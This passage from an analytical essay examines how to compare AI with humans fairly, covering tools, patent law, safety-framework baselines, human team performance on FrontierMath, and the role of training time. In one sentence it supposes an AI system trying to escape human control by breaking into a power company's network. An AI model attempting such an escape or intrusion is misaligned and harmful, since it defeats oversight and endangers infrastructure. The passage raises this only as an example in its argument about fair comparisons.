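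Better tools would probably have prevented some of the human errors. Three out of four people missed or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, which a simple text search would have prevented. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and a web search might have helped them avoid this. On the original 315 questions, people did worst in mathematics and symbol manipulation, at 76 per cent, and best on pictures, at 84 per cent. The models showed the opposite pattern on the final questions, scoring 98 per cent in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 83 per cent on pictures. Calculators and text editors would mostly help people with mathematics and symbol manipulation, where they were already behind the models.

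### "With pen and paper" in patent law

In patent cases, American courts have had to decide which tools people may use for a task to still count as one humans can do. Nobody can patent an abstract idea, and the courts treat mental processes as abstract ideas because those processes are basic tools of science and technology that everyone should be free to use.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court considered a method for converting numbers from one binary code to another. The first code stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 is 0101 0011, and the second is ordinary binary, where 53 is 110101. The court noted that a person could do the conversion mentally, and it refused the patent.

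*CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011) extended this to pen and paper. The patent covered a way of checking an online credit-card purchase by collecting other purchases from the same internet address, making a "map" of the card numbers used and judging from the map whether the new purchase was genuine. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, said that a person could do this on paper, since the map could be just a short list. Putting the same steps on a computer-readable disk did not make them patentable.

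The Federal Circuit decided *SRI v. Cisco* (2019) the other way. The patent covered monitors placed around a computer network, which analysed traffic and combined their reports to detect intruders. The judges upheld it by two votes to one, and said that the human mind was "not equipped" to find suspicious activity by analysing network packets this way. The dissenting judge thought the patent covered little more than the idea of monitoring security with ordinary computers.

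Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office ask whether a human mind could "practically" perform a step, including with pen and paper. Without that word, almost every program would count as a mental process, because a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any calculation. But the office sets no limit on minutes or pages, so lawyers can still argue about which steps are practical.

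The wording of the patent also matters. A claim to a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks would cover three disks, which anyone can solve on paper. An examiner would presumably call the method a mental process, even though writing out the moves for twenty disks would be impractical. Inventors might avoid this problem by limiting their claims to methods that process millions of records at once.

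AI makes it harder to draw the line between what the mind can and cannot practically do. A 2019 example from the patent office treats training a neural network to detect faces as something the mind cannot practically do. In a July 2024 example, a trained network finds and analyses anomalies in data, and the office says a person could do those steps mentally. In an August 2025 memo, the office told examiners not to stretch the category to cover uses of AI that the mind could not practically perform. The office's guidance does not bind the courts, and a step can fall outside this category and still fail for another reason. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule television broadcasts and live events. People had long done such scheduling, and doing it faster with existing machine-learning methods was not enough for a patent.

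Patent law thus lets the human use pen and paper, and considers what people can do in practice. This suits the rule's purpose of keeping ordinary thinking free for everyone. It would be a poor rule for an employer comparing staff with AI, because the employer has no reason to exclude spreadsheets.

### Which tools are part of the AI?

An AI product may run code and search the web while it answers. It also draws on text from its training. Someone comparing it with a person has to decide which of these count as part of the AI itself.

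*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to test the model separately, and such a test would reveal little about the product people use. But Burnell and colleagues admit that, under their rule, a model becomes more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Built-in tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web for historical events, a history test no longer measures its memory.

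One could instead count as a tool anything that can be switched off without changing the model. By this standard, code execution and search are tools, as a calculator is for a person. Memorised text is part of the model, because it is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Similarly, a closed-book exam lets people use what they remember from reading.

Models are trained on far more text than a person could read, though. DeepSeek-V3's training text would take a person about 84,000 years to read without a break. The model cannot have kept most of it word for word, since it was trained on about 22 tokens for every parameter. Its memory is therefore more like that of an extraordinarily well-read person, who knows some famous passages by heart and has a rough idea of the rest, than like a library. Banning books from an exam still disadvantages the person more than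 the model. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, for example, a model could probably recall the standard program, while someone who had never studied programming would have had to work it out.

A hospital choosing software should test it with code execution and search switched on. But Apple's researchers had a reason to switch them off, because they wanted to know whether a model could keep track of a long sequence of moves.

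### Equal tools for both

Burnell and colleagues also propose giving people the same tools as the AI systems they are compared with. This rules out some obviously unfair tests, such as letting a model search the web while a person answers from memory. But the same tool can help one side much more than the other. A code interpreter is almost useless to someone who cannot program, and a search engine is more useful to a system that can read a hundred pages in a few seconds. Paper greatly helps a person with a long calculation but adds little for a model that can already write out its steps.

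The rule also doesn't say which tools both sides should have. Suppose that people and an AI get these scores on a set of accounting problems:

| | No tools for either | Spreadsheet for both |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 90% |
| AI | 75% | 80% |

The AI wins the first comparison and people win the second, although both sides have the same tools in each. The figures are invented, but bans on tools in real exams can have the same effect. A text editor and a calculator might have helped the people who took Humanity's First Exam a good deal. They would probably have helped the models less, because the best models were already close to full marks on questions of that kind.

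Testing both sides with and without the tool at least shows how much each gains from it. An accountancy firm deciding whom to employ should look at the results with the tool, because its accountants will have spreadsheets. The comparison would also need to include the other tools accountants normally use, which by 2026 often include an AI system.

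## When the human's tool does the task itself

An accountant who is allowed to use an AI system can do anything the AI can do, because they can give it the question and hand in its answer. We would learn little from comparing that accountant with the AI. But banning every tool that does part of the work would also rule out calculators and spreadsheets.

### The tool-building argument

In an online discussion of how far people can get by reasoning, one participant doubted that a person with only their brain and a Go board could beat AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, even with infinite time. Another replied that a smart person with infinite time could outperform AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, by writing a better one. The second participant admitted that this might sound silly, but thought it perfectly reasonable to let people use narrow AI for brute-force work, just as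 they would let a language model write short programs to solve parts of a problem.

Extended from Go to every task, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People may use tools.
2. If they lack a tool, they may build it.
3. Given enough time, people could build any AI.
4. Whatever a person does with a machine they built, that person has done.

So people can do whatever any AI can do, and the beyond-human claim is never true. Running an AI by hand leads to the same conclusion, but takes millions of years. When a machine does the arithmetic, people need only the time it takes to build the machine. The argument could therefore also undermine modest beyond-human claims, such as the claim that specialists could not have found a proof within ten years.

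Most comparisons allow some tools, and it is hard to object to people building their own. Someone who writes a ten-line program to look for the divisors of a number has built a tool. But if people can build tools, the list of tools, *K*, depends on the time, *t*. People can add little to their tools in an afternoon, but they might build almost anything in a century. A claim that allows unlimited time therefore doesn't fix the tools unless it also specifies what people may build.

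People could build a better Go program than AlphaGo, and they have already done so. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which beat that version 100 games to 0. In 2019 the programmer David Wu released KataGo, which he wrote largely on his own, starting from DeepMind's published methods. It is trivially true that people could build any AI that already exists. This may become less obvious as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, but people could count the earlier systems as their tools too.

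The argument wrongly treats what the machine does as something its builder has done. When AlphaGo played Lee, Aja Huang, one of its programmers, sat opposite him and placed all of its stones on the board, but nobody thinks that Huang beat Lee. Huang and his colleagues built something that beat Lee, which is a different achievement and perhaps a greater one. The argument replaces the task of winning at Go with the task of getting something to win at Go. If that counts for people, it should count for AI systems as well. Each side would then get credit for whatever it could build a machine to do, and we would learn very little about either from the comparison.

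We have to credit people with some of what their machines do, though. An accountant who adds up a column with a calculator has added it up, by any ordinary standard. Anyone who accepts this but denies that Huang beat Lee needs to draw a line between the calculator and AlphaGo.

### Carrying out a method or finding one

One possible rule allows tools that store or carry out a method people already know, and excludes tools that find the method. A calculator is clearly allowed under this rule, because it divides using a kind of procedure people have long known, and the user decides which numbers to divide.

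Klowden and Tao (2026) make a similar distinction in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. They see AI as a continuation of the tools people have always made for creating and sharing ideas. But they say earlier tools mostly affected secondary parts of research, such as communicating results, whereas AI can automate much of the creation itself.

The proof of the four-colour theorem is a harder case. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest such map. It then has two parts:

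1. The smallest map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions.
2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, it is possible to replace it with a smaller map and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into one of the original.

The smaller map needs only four colours, since the original was the smallest that needed five. So the original needs only four as well, which is a contradiction.

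Mathematicians had known both ideas for decades, and the computer's main job was to carry out a known method by checking the second part for every arrangement. But even in 1976 the computer also did some of the discovery. Appel and Haken used a program while they were working out which arrangements to include, and they later wrote that they were surprised when it began combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than the ones they would have tried.

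The proof was controversial at first because nobody could practically check all of it by hand. Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians came to accept such proofs by learning to publish code that others could run, state separately which results depended on the computer, and provide extra data for checking its output. These practices gave people good reason to believe the theorem, but did not change how much of the proof the computer did.

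The length of the calculation doesn't matter for this test either. In 2016 mathematicians used a computer to prove that however you colour the whole numbers red or blue, some three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour will satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up 200 terabytes, which someone reading 1,000 characters a minute would need about 380,000 years to read. But people designed the search that the computer carried out.

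A language model can carry out a method that a person has chosen, or it can find the method itself. A physicist who gives it an integral and the substitution to use is treating it as a calculator. If someone gives it only the statement of an open problem and it returns a proof, the model has found the method. Many uses are in between, such as when a mathematician suggests a strategy and the model fills in the details. In that case the mathematician is giving the machine a hint, which is the reverse of the situation Gowers described.

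The distinction is useful only if "method" means a plan for the particular problem, because people always know the method if it is described generally enough. AlphaGo's designers knew that they could train a network and use it to guide a search through possible moves, but they did not know which moves would beat Lee. If the general description counts as a method, AlphaGo only carried out its designers' method. In the same sense, trying every possible text is a "known method" for proving any provable theorem. With the narrower meaning, the distinction is a good guide to who made a discovery, though the answer is a matter of degree.

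### What is left when the tool is gone

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by how they affect their users. He calls an abacus a complementary cognitive artefact, because people who practise with one can eventually picture the beads and calculate without it. Maps are similar, since someone who has studied a map can find their way without it. He calls a calculator a competitive artefact, because without it the user is no better at arithmetic than before, and may be worse from lack of practice.

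Allowing only complementary tools in comparisons would exclude calculators. That is too strict for most purposes, since an accountant's employer does not care whether the calculator has improved the accountant's mental arithmetic. Krakauer was interested in how technology affects people, which is a separate question from what they can do with it.

His distinction also depends on how people use a tool. Appel and Haken learned new strategies from their program, while most readers of the proof learned little from the thousands of checks. Klowden and Tao report that many students now turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework and get correct answers without developing the skills the exercises are meant to teach. Another student might use the same model more like an abacus, asking it for a proof, studying the proof for a week and becoming able to prove similar theorems alone.

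Researchers could let people work with a tool for some months, then take it away and test them on new problems. The result would show how much the tool had added to their training, *B*, but not whether they should have the tool, *K*, during the comparison itself.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, just as somebody else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his memory. They point to four features of the case:

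- Otto always has the notebook with him and regularly relies on it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds there without question.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were not sure that the fourth was necessary.

If a tool that meets these conditions is part of the person, then a person who uses it is working unaided. An engineer's pocket calculator meets the first three, though not the fourth, because its answers are new to the engineer. The program for the four-colour theorem fell well short of the conditions, because it ran on university computers that nobody could carry around and many mathematicians refused to accept its output without question.

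Many people carry a language model on their phone all day, get answers within seconds and believe them without checking, so for them it meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because its answers are usually new, but so does the calculator. By the first three conditions, the language model is more a part of its user's mind than Appel and Haken's program was of theirs, although they designed the program and the language model's user may only have typed a question.

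The third condition has an even odder result, since a user who believes whatever the model writes meets it and one who checks every line does not. The careless user would therefore have the better claim to have produced the model's proof. Clark and Chalmers may be right about Otto's beliefs, but their conditions work badly for deciding who deserves credit for a piece of work, which they were never meant to do.

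### Changing the user

A more practical test is to give the tool to someone with no relevant training and compare their success rate with the skilled user's. If the rate hardly falls, the tool does the task by itself, but if it falls sharply, the skilled user was doing a large part of the work.

| Task and tool | Skilled user | Untrained user |
|---|---|---|
| One long division, calculator | 99% | 98% |
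| A company's annual accounts, calculator | 90% | 2% |
| A company's annual accounts, AI system | 93% | 80% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a school might ban calculators from an arithmetic exam while an accountancy exam allows them. The calculator does all of the first task but only a small part of the second. The figures also illustrate how an AI can do most of a task and still leave something for a skilled person to add, such as noticing that an invoice is missing.

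On this test, AlphaGo does the task itself, since anyone who can put a stone on the right point could have taken Huang's place. So does a language model that proves a theorem for someone who cannot follow the proof. Once Appel and Haken had finished their program for proving the four-colour theorem, an untrained person could have run it. But Appel and Haken began with only a computer, and an untrained person with the same computer would not have proved the theorem. The answer depends on which tools were available at the start, so a comparison has to specify a date.

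### Dating the toolkit

AI companies already use the tools available at a specified date as a baseline when they assess whether a model is dangerous. A model that helps people make a weapon adds little risk if they could have made it just as easily without the model, so the companies have to specify which other tools those people would have.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. To decide which risks to track, OpenAI considers whether existing tools, such as those of 2021, would already allow the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". These criteria specify most of the conditions in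 the form for a complete claim, including the people, their tools and the cost.

The 2021 baseline also appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It was still applying that framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level for cybersecurity.

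Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date. It has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

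| Developer | Ability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | speeding up AI research | its own researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic | replacing scarce experts on new biological or chemical weapons | the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | speeding up AI research | progress without significant contributions from AI |

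The two years between 2021 and 2023 matter a lot because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Of the two baselines, only Anthropic's lets people ask GPT-4 for help. If both companies tested the same model on the same people, OpenAI would probably measure a larger benefit.

Comparing every model with the tools of one fixed date prevents risk from building up unnoticed. Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete some laboratory task with the tools of 2021, each year's new model adds 3 percentage points, and a company strengthens its safeguards when a model adds at least 10. If the company compares each model with the previous year's, it finds a 3-point increase every time and never acts. If it compares each model with the tools of 2021, it finds a 12-point increase with the fourth model and acts.

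The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. When the fourth model is released, novices can already use the third, so withholding the fourth would lower their success rate from 17 to 14 per cent, not to the 2021 rate of 5 per cent. A comparison with 2021 shows how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, but it overstates the effect of a company withholding its latest model.

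The old conditions also become harder to reproduce. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and AI wrote many of the pages they find. Researchers could give people a saved copy of the web from 2021, but could not restore the habits people had then. The lowest risk level in OpenAI's governance framework compares a model with public information and search engines without specifying a date, so that baseline rises whenever search engines improve. The baseline at the next level is fixed at 2021.

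Anthropic's threshold for AI research no longer refers to a fixed period. In February 2026, the threshold was for AI to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. The current version compares progress with what the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. This baseline doesn't go out of date, but someone has to estimate how fast research would now be going without AI, and that gets harder each year.

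The cutoff date for the human's tools has to suit the task. A toolkit from 2021 leaves out every language model that could do serious mathematics, but it includes KataGo, and a Go player using it could beat any human champion. For Go, a date before AlphaGo, such as 2014, would make more sense.

Limiting people to the tools of a certain date also doesn't answer the tool-building argument on its own. People who had only the tools of 2021 built GPT-4 within two years, and the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 within five. A comparison that gives them ten years therefore has to forbid them to build such systems. A workable rule might be that specialists may use any software that existed in 2021 and write any program whose method they could explain beforehand, but may not train a model to find the method for them. Some programs will be borderline, such as the one that surprised Appel and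 Haken, but the rule would exclude AlphaGo and allow a calculator.

### The unaided human is getting hard to find

Testing such a claim requires people who are willing and able to work without AI. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers, who listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected to be faster.

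METR began a larger study later that year, but in February 2026 it reported that many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for 50 dollars an hour. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI.

This biases the result, because the missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 per cent of the total time. If the developer leaves half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the measured saving would be only about 17 per cent. The developers who still agree to work without AI may also be unusual, for instance because they benefit less from it.

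Klowden and Tao expect it to become harder to avoid using AI. Even a mathematician who avoids it will have colleagues and students who use it, and will read papers they wrote with it. If students also learn less because AI does their exercises, people without AI in 2030 may be worse at some tasks than people without AI were in 2020, and an AI could overtake them at those tasks without improving.

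Evaluators have also allowed people to use AI, as METR did with the experts in RE-Bench. A recent example is *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI systems can build AI agents for businesses. In each of seven tasks, the builder must question a simulated customer, explore the company's systems and produce a working agent, such as one that checks invoices or handles airline bookings.

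Srivastava and colleagues note that tests of agents rarely include a comparison with a "non-AI" baseline, and they added human participants to help fill the gap. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. But the participants could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI they were compared with.

The people averaged 58 points out of 100 across the seven tasks, and the AI averaged 54. People did much better at checking invoices (99 against 72), and the AI did better at making slides (70 against 54). The people got 83 per cent of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 4.8. The people kept asking questions while they worked, whereas the AI tended to ask first and then build.

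The difference of four points is not a reliable measure of what a person adds to Opus 4.8. With only two people per task, it could easily be chance. The AI's average also covers only successful attempts, which raises it. And the two sides used different software around the model. The newer Opus 5 scored 59 per cent on the benchmark's main measure in Claude Code and 45 per cent in the software that the AI side used for the human comparison, so some of the human advantage may come from Claude Code. These results also don't show how well the participants would have done in four hours without AI.

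### Is a person with AI the fair rival?

Perhaps researchers should stop looking for unaided people to compare with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that biology does not fix what people can do, because technology has extended human abilities throughout history. On their view, researchers should compare an AI acting alone with people who can use AI. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

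This is a sensible comparison for their subject, which includes whether AI systems could escape human control. If an AI system tried to break into a power company's network, the company's engineers would use AI too, so the outcome would depend on how well they defended the network with it.

But a person with an AI has a built-in advantage over the same AI, because they can always hand in its answer unchanged. Suppose that a person working alone solves 30 per cent of some set of problems, that the AI solves 80 per cent, and that their failures are independent. If the person can recognise a correct answer, the two together solve

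> 1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 86 per cent.

So the person with AI wins, and would still win if the AI improved to 99 per cent. The person loses only by overruling the AI when it is right, which does happen. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

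Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison therefore answers a different question from whether humans could have done what an AI did. In the example, a firm deciding whether to keep its staff should compare 86 per cent with 80, and weigh the difference against their salaries. Someone who wants to know whether the AI did something that people could not should compare 80 per cent with 30. Both comparisons are fair, but researchers can measure the 30 per cent needed for the second only while skilled people are still willing to work without AI.

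## More people, more training and more money

In the last example, one person working alone solves 30 per cent of the problems and the AI solves 80 per cent. Suppose ten people of the same ability attempt every problem separately. If their failures are independent and somebody can recognise a correct answer, at least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, of the problems. The human score is now higher than the AI's, although no individual has become better at the task. Under the same assumptions, a second attempt would raise the AI's score to 96 per cent.

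### Who counts as "humans"

A claim that humans can do something may be true because a few people have done it, sometimes with the help of many others. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and they depended on the roughly 400,000 others who worked on the Apollo programme. Only one or two people have recited 70,000 decimal places of pi. Similarly, "humans could have proved this theorem" may mean that a typical mathematician could have proved it, that the best specialist or a team could have, or that somebody somewhere would have.

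The difference between the last of these and the others is easy to miss. Imagine a problem that each of 50,000 mathematicians has one chance in 10,000 of solving in a year. If they all work on it independently, the chance that somebody succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

So mathematicians as a group can solve the problem within a year, by almost any standard of reliability. But if a person must have a high success rate to count as able to solve it, none of the 50,000 can, even though about five of them do.

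The same numbers could also arise if five of the mathematicians have exactly the right background and are certain to succeed, while the rest have no chance. Someone who doesn't know which five they are would still give each person one chance in 10,000, even though some of them can reliably solve the problem. One way to tell the two cases apart is to set everyone a second problem of the same kind. The first winners will succeed again if they had the right background, but will almost certainly fail if they were lucky.

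The 99.3 per cent figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that every method now known fails on the problem, and that if one does work, each person has one chance in 5,000 of solving it. Each mathematician's overall chance is still one in 10,000, but the group's is only about 50 per cent, and doubling the number of mathematicians would hardly change it.

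Paying 50,000 mathematicians 100,000 dollars each for a year's work would cost 5 billion dollars. A budget of 100 million dollars would pay for 1,000 mathematicians. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of them would find a solution would be 9.5 per cent.

An AI's best result out of many runs benefits from selection in the same way. For example, on the 48 very hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs but eight in total, because it solved two in each run that it missed in the other. With the same one-in-eight chance of solving every problem on every run, it would have solved about eleven in total. The shortfall suggests that some problems were much easier for the model than others, so the second run mostly repeated the successes of the first.

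More runs may not help indefinitely either. Some evidence suggests that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, so it would eventually reach 100 per cent. A researcher tested this by running GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, the wider collection that includes those 48 problems. The resulting article, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, states its conclusion in the title.

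A fair comparison therefore needs a similar amount of selection on both sides. It is unfair to compare an AI's best proof from a thousand runs with one mathematician's year of work, or a single run with the work of everyone who has ever thought about the problem.

### What a team can divide

The 50,000 mathematicians all attempted the whole problem. A team can instead divide the work, but usually not all of it. Let *s* be the share of a task that has to happen in sequence, and suppose that people can split the rest evenly. If one person needs time *t*, then *n* people need

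> *t*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. For a ten-year project with *s* = 0.2 it gives:

| People | Years needed | Years of salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 208 |

The project takes at least two years, no matter how many people join. The salary figures are based on everyone staying on the payroll while they wait for the sequential parts to be finished.

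Real teams do worse, because people also have to explain things to each other. If each member adds about four days of meetings and explanations to the ten-year project, a team of about 28 is fastest, finishing in just under 2.6 years. A team of 100 would take about 3.1 years.

Calculating mathematical tables is close to an ideal case for dividing work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second small group calculated starting values. By the usual account, another 60 to 80 people then only added and subtracted.

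The workers only needed to add because the tables used the method of differences. The square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. Someone who has never heard of squares can therefore continue the table by adding 2 to 7, which gives 9, and then 9 to 16, which gives 25. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a similar one is close enough over a short stretch of the table. Each worker could take a separate stretch without waiting for the others.

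In 1938 the US government set up a similar project in New York, partly to give work to the unemployed, and it grew to about 450 human computers. Many knew little arithmetic when they arrived, so the mathematician Gertrude Blanch and her colleagues designed worksheets that divided the work so that one group only added and another only multiplied. This meant that people who could not have calculated an entry alone could help produce whole volumes.

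Forecasting the weather by hand is harder to divide among people. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 human computers in a theatre, each working on one part of the world map, and estimated that they could just keep pace with the weather. They could work on different parts of the map at the same time, but nobody could calculate the weather at nine o'clock until the whole group had finished six o'clock.

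Some tasks cannot be divided. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that consists of squaring a number, keeping the remainder after a division, squaring that, and so on about 80 trillion times. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to divide the steps without Rivest's secret key. A faster processor core therefore shortens the work, but adding more cores of the same speed does not. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after running one core for about three and a half years.

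It is hard to say how well mathematical discovery can be divided among people. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, and within 37 days 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments and more or less found one. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone and in secret. We can't work out *s* from either case, because nobody knows how long Gowers would have needed alone or how long a team would have needed to prove Fermat's theorem.

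Richard Ngo's definition of a *t*-AGI, which compares AI with experts who have time *t*, has a version for groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. A commenter objected that 8 billion people cannot in practice work together on a task for a year. Even if they could, they would not finish the project in the table, which takes at least two years. An AI could beat all of humanity at such a project just by doing the sequential part faster.

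Smaller values of *n* are more useful. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 agents, so the natural human comparison is a large research community, not one mathematician. But nobody has measured how a community of that size performs on a set problem, and most tests of human teams involve far fewer people.

### Forty people against FrontierMath

In one of the better tests, held in 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, invited about forty people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes them as exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, which then contained 300 questions, ranging from undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields Medal winners. Participants could search the internet and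 write programs, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The winning team received 1,000 dollars.

Seven of the problems were general enough for a strong undergraduate to attempt. The other sixteen came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI chose them to suit the experts taking part. It wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, in which it thought AI was already far ahead of any one person.

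| Who had to solve the problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| An average team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, one attempt | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

Whether o4-mini beat humans depends on how many people are counted together. It did better than the average team of four or five, but worse than all forty people combined. Its lead over the average team was small, at five problems (22 per cent) to about 4.4 (19 per cent). Each problem it solved was also solved by at least one team.

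Epoch AI estimated human performance at between 20 and 30 per cent. It thought 19 per cent was too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and 35 per cent too high, because the teams had eight attempts between them and the model had one. The time limit may also have held people back. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

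The estimate is even less certain for the benchmark as a whole. Research-level problems made up 70 per cent of the contest but only 40 per cent of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the two human scores rose to about 30 and 52 per cent. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37 per cent, though it had scored only 19 per cent on the full benchmark. The adjusted human scores may therefore be much too high too.

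According to Digital Applied (2026), a later audit by Epoch AI also found errors in 42 per cent of the original FrontierMath problems. If the contest's 23 problems were typical, about ten had errors, and the markers may have rejected some correct answers from both sides.

AI has since solved nearly all of the benchmark. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, and Digital Applied puts Claude Fable 5 at about 88 per cent on Tier 4, a set of problems harder than any in the contest. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent on that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even without a precise human score, it is clear that eight teams with an afternoon would lose to GPT-6 Astra. We would need a new experiment to find out how forty specialists would do with a year.

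### Do years of training count?

The contest lasted four and a half hours, but some participants had studied mathematics for ten years or more. Counting those years as time on the task can completely change a comparison.

Suppose an AI solves a problem in one hour and a specialist needs 100. A novice would first have to study for 10,000 hours, which is about five years of full-time work, and would then also need 100. If study time doesn't count, the AI is 100 times as fast as the specialist, and a novice who gets 100 hours fails. If it does count, the novice and the specialist both need 10,100 hours, because the specialist did the same studying earlier, and the AI is 10,100 times as fast as either.

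A comparison that counts a person's training has to count the AI's as well. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train DeepSeek-V3, and by that count people seem to learn faster. But an hour of chip time is not comparable with an hour of study, and neither total is a good measure of the training needed for a single problem, because both kinds of training are used for many problems.

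It makes more sense to spread the training over everything it is used for. If a specialist trains for 10,000 hours and then works for 80,000, the training adds an eighth of an hour to each hour of work, so a 100-hour problem counts as 112.5 hours. A popular AI model answers so many questions that its training adds very little to each. A novice who learns the subject to solve one problem has to count all 10,000 hours.

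Some people who start training would also never reach the necessary level. If only one student in four does, and the others give up halfway through, producing each specialist takes 25,000 hours of study instead of 10,000. Counting only the specialists' own hours underestimates the total, just as timing only the successful attempts makes a task look shorter than it is.

Whether to count the years of study depends on who is asking. A company that already employs the specialist can ignore them, since using an AI saves it none of that time. A country with no specialists has to count those years or pay to bring people in from abroad. In the form for a complete claim, anything people learn before the clock starts counts as training, *B*, and anything they learn afterwards uses up the time, *t*. Given a month, the specialist in the example has a good chance and the novice has none, but given ten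 years their chances may be similar.

### When people could do it but nobody would pay

Following a car takes no special talent, and enough police officers could in theory follow any car for as long as they liked. American judges have had to decide whether that makes it acceptable for a machine to do the same cheaply. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the judges ask whether the tracking counts as a search. If it does, the police generally need a warrant.

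In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents who suspected a nightclub owner of drug trafficking attached a GPS device to the Jeep he drove. They had a warrant but did not keep to its terms. The device recorded the car's movements for 28 days and sent back more than 2,000 pages of data.

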